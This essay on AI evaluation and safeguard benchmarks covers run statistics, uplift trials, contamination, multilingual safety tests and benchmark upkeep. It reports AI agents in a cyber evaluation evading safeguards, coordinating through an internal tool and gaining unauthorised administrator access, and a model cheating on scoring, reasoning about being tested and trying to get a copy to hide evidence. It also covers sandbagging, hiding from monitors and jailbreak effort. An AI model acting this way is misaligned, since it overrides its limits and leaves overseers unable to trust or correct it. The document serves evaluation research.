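AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In results published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. If the pass mark were 50%, GPT-5.5 would appear to be below it and Mythos Preview above it.

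Ten runs are too few to support this. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out which underlying success rates are compatible with a small number of runs. If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate runs from 11% to 60%. If it succeeds in 6, the interval runs from 31% to 83%. Both intervals contain the 50% pass mark, so a developer could not use the first result to prove that its model is below the mark, and a regulator could not use the second to prove that a model is above it. Even a model that failed all ten runs could have an underlying success rate of up to 28%.

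Two models with different scores may be equally capable. If two laboratories each ran the same model ten times, and its true success rate was 50%, their results would differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time by chance.

A Wilson interval excludes a pass mark of 50% when the number of runs, n, is greater than 0.96/(p − 0.5)², where p is the observed success rate. If the observed rates stayed at 30% and 60%, the first model would need 25 runs and the second 97. For example, 9 successes in 30 runs give an interval of 17–48%, and 60 in 100 give 50.2–69.1%. The 25 and 97 runs are minimums, since an institute that planned 97 runs for a model with a true rate of 60% would have only about an even chance of a clear result. To raise the chance to 80%, it would need roughly 194 runs, or 47 for a model with a true rate of 30%. At 100 million tokens a run, 194 runs could use more than 19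 billion tokens.

More runs would only show how well a model attacks this particular network. AISI had two such simulations in May, and its separate set of shorter cyber tasks had only six that take experts eight hours or more. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can differ significantly on the questions in a test without differing significantly on similar questions in general. A treaty would presumably cover network attacks in general, so it would need more tasks as well as more runs, as with the flaw-finding programs. Many test results now include no estimate of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically give a single figure with no confidence interval.

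Testers also have to test the same version of a model. The Mythos Preview that finished 6 of 10 runs was newer than the one in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which finished 3 of 10. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, thinks the difference between versions explains part of a public disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5. Some people were citing tests of an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while others had results for the stronger version that Anthropic gave to outside partners. If a specification had named only "Claude Mythos Preview", testers could have followed it with either version and correctly reported different results.

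### From a score to a danger

Two laboratories can agree on a score that measures the wrong thing. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is about attacks on industrial control systems. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the simulation, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A government that knew only that the model had failed might have concluded, without good evidence, that it was bad at such attacks.

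Successes need the same careful interpretation. AISI's networks have no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Finishing "The Last Ones" therefore shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once inside. AISI says it cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

The most thorough check on what written tests predict comes from biology. AI models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and virology, and many people worried that they would help beginners make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in mid-2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the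 other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was whether people completed three core steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and making virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps even when they didn't finish.

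This is weaker evidence against a danger than it appears, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that, by their own calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have made no difference or slightly reduced success, but a five-fold improvement looks unlikely.

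Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why good test scores did not lead to more success. First, experts write the questions for the written tests and use the correct technical terms, while beginners may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly step. Second, the participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches things that are hard to put into text.

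A written test with expert questions may still be a good guide to what a model offers an expert, since the trial only looked at beginners. The models in the trial are also more than a year old now, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. An international benchmark would do best to use such trials as an occasional check on what a written score means for a particular kind of user, because they are too slow to run on every model. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while this one was still running, and the participants started using them.

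Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known risks with preset triggers, while two test for risks that nobody foresaw. An international benchmark would probably share this weakness, because laboratories need fixed tasks to compare their results.

Estimating risk from a valid capability score requires further information, such as how many attackers could use the model and how quickly companies fix their software. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that engineers can specify how nuclear and aerospace systems may fail, but not how general-purpose AI may fail in open-ended use. The European Union's code of practice asks companies for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts haven't agreed on what that is.

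### Tests that a model recognises or remembers

Evaluation awareness means that a model detects it is being tested and behaves differently. Volkswagen built something similar into its diesel cars, whose software detected the laboratory emissions test and ran the full emission controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

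METR saw substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. This is a reason for concern, but METR gives no figure for how often it happened or how much it changed the results. Such awareness could lower a model's score if the model detects a test of dangerous skills and deliberately underperforms, or raise it if the model attacks the scoring system, as Sol did.

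METR worries more about how later models will behave. It found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because the cheating was easy to see. If a later model showed much less bad behaviour, it might be behaving better, or it might have learned to hide from its monitors. OpenAI had already reported cases in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Testers have several partial remedies. They can make tasks look more like real work, or run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the scores. They can also read the model's reasoning, which is more informative if the developer has not trained the model to make that reasoning look good. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding such training and for monitoring its internal use of the model. METR does not think ordinary pre-release testing can settle the matter, because testers would need deep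 access to the company's internal systems.

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, because the model may remember the answers instead of solving the problems. Suppose 31 of the 200 programs in the flaw-finding test had leaked. A model that solved all of these but only 55% of the others would score 62% and cross a 60% threshold that it would otherwise have missed. Yu and colleagues warn that as developers train on more of the internet, models may already have seen examples that were supposed to be held back.

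The usual remedy is to keep the test secret. NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Testers can also compare scores on public and secret tasks, but a gap can be hard to interpret. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Its overall score of 7.8% presumably comes from secret games. Either contamination or harder secret games could explain the difference. Testers could check by running a model whose training ended before the public games came out. If it showed the same gap, difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

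### What a specification would have to fix

An international specification would need to answer all of these questions before anyone ran the test. The table shows what such a specification might contain for the flaw-finding benchmark.

| Item | Possible wording for the flaw-finding benchmark |
|---|---|
| Claim | Finding one memory error in a program of up to 10,000 lines; a periodic check against flaws in real software |
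| Model | The exact version, with a new test if the developer changes it |
| Harness | A common one for comparing models and the developer's best one for finding the upper range; both scores published |
| Budget | Two hours and four attempts, then a longer run if the score is still rising |
| Cheating | Exact instructions to the model, a method for searching the logs, and failure as the main rule; the scores under the other rules published too |
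| Uncertainty | A 95% interval that covers programs of this kind in general |
| Decision | Which number the threshold applies to, and who loses if the interval contains it |
| Leaks | New programs mixed with older ones, with separate scores |
| Recognition | Some programs presented as ordinary work, with separate scores |

The decision row could cause the most argument, because more testing will not always settle a close result. The institute would need about 1,700 programs instead of 200 to raise the bottom of the invented model's interval from 56% to above the 60% threshold, assuming the score stayed at 62%. States might accept that much testing for a few serious dangers. Otherwise they would have to agree in advance whether a model in the uncertain zone counts as above the threshold, which is a political choice about which mistake is worse.

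The harness row is the hardest to specify, because getting the best out of a model depends partly on the testers' skill. A specification could require developers to hand over the settings behind their own best score, and give testers a fixed time to match or beat it. OpenAI set some precedent for this when it gave METR a guide to setting up its own harness for outside testers. But a developer that would face restrictions after a high score has little reason to look for the best settings, so testers would still need enough time, money and expertise to look for themselves.

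## Measuring safeguards

A capability test shows what a model can do when skilled people help it. In a safeguard test, skilled people work against the system. They try to get harmful help from it, or check whether its operators would notice and stop harmful actions it takes on its own. A method that works well for testing capabilities can therefore give misleading results for safeguards.

The flaw-finding benchmark needs only a model and a harness. A stranger's ability to get an attack program out of the same model also depends on the filters around it, the rules on who may open an account and the staff who read the alerts, so two companies could run identical models and have very different safeguards. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of a system's safety as a research priority separate from system evaluations.

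The Panel came to a similar view after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer. It made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that the agents got around the test's safeguards, coordinated through an internal tool not built for that purpose, and gained unauthorised internet and administrator access. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the models were taking part in a cyber evaluation with deliberately reduced guardrails. Their usual refusal rate would have been a poor measure of the danger, because the safeguards that mattered were containment and monitoring.

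In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Panel member Qinghua Lu called for "system-level assurance, covering both the AI itself and the system around it". She did not propose a metric for it there. The Panel thinks layered defences and independent scrutiny, which aviation and medicine already use, may not be enough for agents that become harder to monitor.

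Attackers also adapt, whereas a planted memory error stays the same while a model looks for it. A person trying to defeat a safeguard changes approach after each refusal and can tell others what worked. The Panel adds that the adversary may be the AI agent itself, since current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The Panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

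Safeguard results go out of date quickly too. The invented model's 62% remains true of that version, but a company can weaken its safeguards without changing the model, for example by loosening a filter or cutting the night shift that reads alerts. Someone can also publish a new attack the day after the test. A safeguard result therefore needs a date and a description of the whole system, as well as the model's version number.

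### Four things a tester could count

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the harmful-completion rate, the share of harmful requests in a fixed set that the system fulfils. Shaik and colleagues report it alongside a safe-refusal rate and an ambiguity rate, and the three add up to 100%. Another laboratory can easily repeat this measurement.

A safety benchmark's score covers only the requests in its test set, and it usually counts a tip on shoplifting the same as help with a nerve agent. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Weak models can also look safe, as GPT-2 may when compared with GPT-5. On one of the benchmarks that Shaik and colleagues ran, the two smallest versions of a model ranked above the larger ones.

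Testers could instead measure how much expert effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. Safe makers have long used ratings like this. In the United States, a TL-30 safe has withstood 30 minutes of work by skilled testers with ordinary tools. Hours of effort are a better guide than a pass rate to how a safeguard would hold up against determined attackers, but they depend on who the experts are, what access they have and what they already know. The test is also hard to repeat, because an expert who has found a way in will be much faster the second time. If the team gives up after 40 hours, testers learn only that it would have needed more than 40. The rating also misses how easily attacks on AI services spread. A burglar has to drill each safe separately, but an attack on an AI service may work for every user as soon as somebody posts it online.

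For agents, the natural measure is the share of bad actions that monitoring catches. Nobody can count the bad actions that went unnoticed, so a tester has to plant some. If a monitor flags 190 of 200 planted actions, its catch rate is 95%. That rate reveals little about kinds of action the tester did not think of, or about agents that hide what they are doing, as some did in the OpenAI incident. It also ignores delay, since an alert counts as a catch even if an engineer reads it two days after the attack finished.

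The last quantity is the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the system turns down. Testers need it alongside the others because a system that refuses everything has a harmful-completion rate of zero. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of legitimate ones. In a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones and refuse about 10,000 legitimate ones, roughly 100 for each harmful request it stopped. The rate counts all refusals equally, though one may mildly annoy a novelist and another may stop a hospital toxicologist from doing her job.

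### A 99% filter and a persistent attacker

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests in a fixed set. If each of an attacker's attempts has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The attacker may need only one success, because he can keep the answer. To hold his chance of succeeding below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the filter could let through only about one attempt in 19,500. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would have to make about 58,400 attempts without the filter failing once.

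Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from refusals is more likely to succeed than the table suggests, while someone who repeats a request that the filter is good at catching may never get through.

Other parts of the system can matter more than the filter. Suppose the filter blocks 99% of attempts, and each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of leading the company to close the account. An attacker who keeps trying has a chance of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, of succeeding before the account is closed. If he can open ten accounts, his chance rises to 84%. The outcome then depends largely on how well the company's identity checks prevent him from opening more accounts, which doesn't affect the filter's 99% score.

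### Ten languages

Safeguards can also vary with the language of the request. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest joint government test of this, the Network's multilingual exercise. Institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

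The institutes took up to 699 prompts per language from three existing sets. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules). Some prompts were harmless and included for comparison. Native speakers checked the translations, Singapore's institute ran the tests, and a third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People from the institutes then reviewed the answers, and their verdicts overrode the AI judge's.

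On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with all results within about 10–15% of the English ones. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. However, both models handled privacy requests better in some other languages than in English.

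The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These errors are as large as the differences between languages that the institutes wanted to measure, so an automated version of the test could have ranked the languages wrongly. In the most common error, the model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) dates this exercise to February 2025 and notes that automated judging in a later joint test of agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

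In the Cantonese part of the exercise, Canada's institute translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts no longer tested misuse at all under those rules, and better translation cannot solve this problem. An international benchmark would have to specify whose law decides what counts as harmful, at least for subjects such as privacy and copyright, on which states would probably find it harder to agree than on nerve agents.

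Vij and colleagues treat their results as indicative because they used one run per language for the final figures, had few reviewers for most languages, and aimed mainly to improve the method. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap in a smaller test of another model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (9.3%). An automated classifier labelled the answers, so some labels may be wrong. The English result is also compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, because only 75 requests were tested.

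The Panel took up the same subject in a November thematic brief on AI capacity. According to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network (UNIN), the Panel found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. The Panel recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages and sees value in test sets that native speakers help develop.

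Local test sets make results harder to compare, because Kenya's prompts about mobile-phone fraud might be harder than Japan's about privacy. A benchmark could have a common core in every language and a local part with a separate score. The Network has already partly done this. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the later test of agents, although Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading the exercise ran and scored the tasks.

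### Grades and hours

The multilingual exercise took 400 of its prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate is probably the closest thing to a common safeguard benchmark for chat systems. Its first full version, from December 2024, covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. It has about 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 hidden ones for the official grade. MLCommons uses a group of AI models to evaluate the answers, then compares the share of answers that break its rules with the share for a reference system based on small, freely available models.

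| Grade | Rule-breaking answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many |
| Fair | More than one and a half times, up to three times as many |
| Poor | More than three times as many |

The grades are easy for buyers to understand, but only the top one has a fixed limit. "Good" means that a system is about as safe as the reference, so a company's grade could fall when MLCommons picks a safer reference, even if its product stays the same. Even the top grade is weak assurance against a persistent attacker. If a system fails on 0.1% of attempts, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 693 independent tries. That is a harsh standard for AILuminate, which tests single requests that ordinary users or unskilled wrongdoers might make. MLCommons has since published a draft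 jailbreak benchmark that measures how much a system's safety drops under attack.

AISI measures how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported that its experts had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested, so every system would have failed a pass-or-fail test. But the effort varied greatly. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

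This is good evidence that a developer can make attacks take much longer, at least in a field where it has concentrated its defences. It does not show that the second system would withstand other attackers, or attacks on other subjects, for seven hours. For a dangerous capability, a regulator would learn more from AISI's kind of test than from an AILuminate grade. But AISI's tests need scarce experts, and a team in another country might take two hours or 20 to break the same system.

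### Should the test be public?

Publishing a safeguard benchmark could help attackers. Prompts that got past the safeguards would show them what works, and scores by language or subject would show them which weak spots to try next. Publication also lets developers train their models for the test. Yu and colleagues warn that fixed metrics encourage gaming, an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target.

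Supporters of a common benchmark can reply that testers could publish the method, including the categories, scoring rule and error calculation, while a custodian keeps the prompts and any successful attacks secret. Disclosure could also vary by audience. The public might see an overall result with its date and the system's version, regulators might see the scores for each subject, and only the developer and the testers would see the attacks that worked. AILuminate already separates practice prompts from hidden ones. In the multilingual exercise, by contrast, the institutes published the prompts and named the two models, but did not reveal which model had which score. That arrangement is sensible for improving a method, but a regulator could not act on the results.

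The reply addresses the concern about training to the test better than the concern about helping attackers. Attackers could use even a bare grade to choose which product to try first. The testers could delay publishing the grade until the developer has fixed the weakness, but customers would then go on relying on a weak system without knowing it. Some delay still seems justified when the weakness concerns weapons and a repair takes days. Attackers can already practise on the publicly available service, so a benchmark that revealed only a grade would probably add little to what they can find out.

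### When users can remove the safeguards

A delay does not help if the developer cannot make the repair, as with downloaded copies of open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the parameters, so anyone can download a copy, run it on their own computers and change it. A user can leave out a separate filter or retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot monitor or recall these copies, or cut off a user by closing an account.

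All three models in the multilingual tests above are open-weight, and the scores describe them as their developers released them. The scores are useful to a hospital that installs one unchanged and wants to know how it will respond to patients in Kiswahili, but they are almost no help in predicting what a determined person could do with the model. If one open-weight model refuses 99% of harmful requests and another 70%, a few hours of retraining may erase the difference.

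The other quantities change as well. Expert effort becomes the computing time and skill needed to remove the safeguard, and only one person has to remove it before sharing the altered copy. A catch rate is meaningful only where somebody runs the model as a service and monitors it. False refusals matter less, because users can remove those too.

Testers have to measure an open-weight model's dangerous capabilities before release, with its safeguards removed. They should retrain the model as an attacker might, because a score from the untouched version could be too low. A developer can still reduce the danger by leaving certain material out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to recover. If that works, the model will score lower on the capability test.

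An international benchmark that ranked the safeguards of hosted and open-weight models together would mislead its readers. It could report how both kinds behave as released, but it would need to report their resistance to a determined attacker separately. The same problem can arise with a closed model if someone steals its parameters, because the thief can then run it like an open-weight model, without the company's filters, account checks and monitoring.

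## Keeping a benchmark sound: secrecy, correction and retirement

Any benchmark needs upkeep, whether it measures capabilities or safeguards. Tasks leak, experts find mistakes in the answer key, and models improve until nearly all get full marks. The custodian is the body that holds the secret tasks, corrects them, issues new versions and eventually retires the set.

No international body maintains AI benchmarks yet, so the best evidence on how to keep them sound comes from private organizations. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has published a detailed record of its corrections. OpenAI has audited two widely used coding benchmarks. None of these three benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, but an organization maintaining one that did would have the same work to do.

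### The custodian's work

A benchmark's custodian first has to commission the tasks. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write original problems. It made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there estimated that the set cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The custodian should also write down what the tasks cover. Only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed do this explicitly.

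The custodian then decides who may see which tasks. Showing developers nothing would be the simplest rule, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has all 290 private problems in the easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also has 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI holds back the rest, partly to check whether access helps. In the easier tiers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but this is a weak check. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, a standard test in the easier tiers would miss any gap smaller than about 15 points.

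Tasks can also leak while a test is running. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of AI testing, recommends that custodians send out tasks through an online interface, log every access and rotate the hidden part of the set. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives the tasks and could keep a copy. Epoch AI avoided this with one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by running it on another company's servers, which was possible because the model is open-weight.

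Testers should also log technical failures during each run. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems, and most of these counted as wrong answers. The model scored 2%, and someone who saw only that score would have assumed it missed the other 47 problems because the mathematics was too hard.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also shows how corrections work. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grading software, so staff could re-grade the stored answers. The other was in the problem itself, so the models had answered the wrong question and had to try again. Epoch AI re-ran only the models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, which saved money but left the weaker models with results from the faulty problem. *DeepFact* (2026) suggests a general rule that every result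 should name the benchmark version, and that comparisons over time should use either a frozen copy of the test or old answers re-scored under one version. Re-scoring is possible only if the custodian has kept the answers, and re-running only if the old model is still available, but companies often withdraw old models.

Corrections can have legal effects. Suppose a model succeeds in 448 of 800 attempts on the flaw-finding benchmark, or 56%, below the 60% threshold. The institute later removes 20 of the 200 programs after discovering that nobody could have triggered their planted flaws. The score rises to 448 of 720, or 62%, which puts the unchanged model above the threshold, perhaps months after its release. A rule would have to specify whether the developer must then call in the second laboratory, and from what date.

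Version numbers can warn users about such changes if everyone reads them the same way. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* suggests changing the first digit when the definition of the test changes, the second for new tasks and the third for fixes. Epoch AI changed only the second digit when it gave models ten times as many tokens, although that arguably made the benchmark a different test. Either convention can work if the custodian explains it.

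Some developers change published scores without adding a version number. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it first reported a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. A few hours later, it changed the figure to 2%. It also lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4% and changed four other measures. Fortune (2026) traced the changes through copies in an internet archive. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance. That may well be true, but readers cannot check it without a record of the fixes.

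The custodian's last job is to retire the benchmark. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven grounds for doing so, including saturation (scores so near the maximum that they no longer separate models), leaked answers, labelling errors and tasks that no longer matter. Some faults justify retiring only part of a benchmark, while others justify retiring all of it. The custodian would publish its reasons, explain how to read old scores, notify the main users and allow appeals. Public bodies could do the same for benchmarks whose makers have abandoned them. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European Union's AI Office publish lists of retired benchmarks and give companies a deadline to update their documents.

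They set no numerical limits for any of the grounds, so a custodian would have to choose its own, such as retiring a set once two models have scored above 90%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting evaluations, asks for such triggers in advance. It is best to set them then because nobody yet knows whose score will suffer.

### Who found the faults

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair reported faults in open-source software. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three reviewers for each, and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw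 was a test that required an unstated detail, such as a particular function name, and rejected correct repairs without it.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked out the problems most likely to be faulty. Even so, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, are flawed. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading models were probably close to a limit that nobody knew about.

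OpenAI was criticising its own earlier work, which makes the findings more credible. But it also sells models that people judge by this benchmark, and a developer whose scores have stopped rising benefits if people blame the test. OpenAI started from problems its model had failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but was unlikely to find any that were too easy. An independent custodian would also need to audit the problems that models pass.

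OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, as the replacement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher had judged 200 of the tasks (27.4%) broken, and a separate group of engineers had judged 249 (34.1%) broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must pass at least 56 of the 200 that the agents judged broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests too lax to catch an incomplete repair.

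This time OpenAI was auditing somebody else's benchmark, but it had to withdraw its own advice. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because it found that some models were copying solutions from the projects' recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The two companies found different faults because they looked for different things, which is a good argument for having more than one auditor.

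Epoch AI's own review uncovered the FrontierMath errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted check had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people reviewed the set, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, staff corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's reputation depends on the quality of its tests, which gave it reason both to repair the set and to keep quiet about how bad it had been.

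In Tier 4, staff corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If every one of those faults had made a right answer count as wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the old version, too low to pass a regulatory threshold of 70%.

Tests on dangerous subjects have similar faults. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a check of MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. OpenAI thinks errors are now much easier to find because AI models can help look for them, and Epoch AI's review supports this. A custodian that relied on one company's model to check the tasks would give that company influence over a test of its own models. The custodian should therefore use models from several companies and leave the final decision to people.

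### Tasks age faster than law

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98%, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set. Corrections explain some of the rise, because the early scores come from the faulty version, but a test on which a model misses only one problem can measure little further improvement.

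| What | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Best score from 23.3% to 80.3% | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Launch to a claimed 98% | 14 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Release to OpenAI's withdrawal of support | 18 months |
| Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases | Adoption to entry into force, 2016–2019 | Just over 2 years |
| A typical ISO standard | Proposal to publication | About 3 years |
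| Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol | Adoption to entry into force, 2012–2020 | 8 years |

The treaty figures leave out the years of negotiation before adoption. If a committee had started writing Tier 4 into an ISO standard on the day Tier 4 launched, models would have exhausted the problems before the committee was halfway through, and more than a third of the original set would have needed correction or removal.

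A treaty or statute can therefore name a custodian and set out how it must commission, guard, correct and retire tasks, but it can hardly list the tasks themselves. Similarly, education laws may specify the exam board and the subjects, but not next summer's questions.

If version 2 of the flaw-finding benchmark is harder than version 1, a model needs more skill to score 60%, so the threshold has to be adjusted. The custodian could run the same models on both versions. If those scoring around 60% on the first scored around 47% on the second, it would move the threshold to 47%. The statistics are routine, but the new threshold determines which developers have a legal duty, so governments may be reluctant to leave the adjustment to technicians.

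Better design might make a benchmark last longer. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical questions that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so there is no answer key that could be stolen or contain errors. Astra scored 3%. But by the end of October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI. None of the models tested so far had training data recent enough to include the solutions, but later models will. The design is also hard to use for testing dangerous capabilities, because nobody should ask models to solve open problems in weapon design.

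### A benchmark that one developer owned

If the law names a custodian instead of a task set, who pays the custodian matters a great deal. FrontierMath is the best-documented case. OpenAI commissioned and owns its 300 core problems, but the public learned of OpenAI's role only on 20 December 2024, the day the company announced o3. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI reported that o3 had solved slightly more than 25% of the problems, when other models had solved less than 2%.

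Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for their work. Critics on LessWrong argued that some would have refused had they known, because they thought their work would help warn the public about dangerous progress. The critics also objected that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The more serious objection was that OpenAI could gain an advantage without breaking the promise, by running the problems on many experimental models and keeping the changes that raised the score. Its competitors could not do the same.

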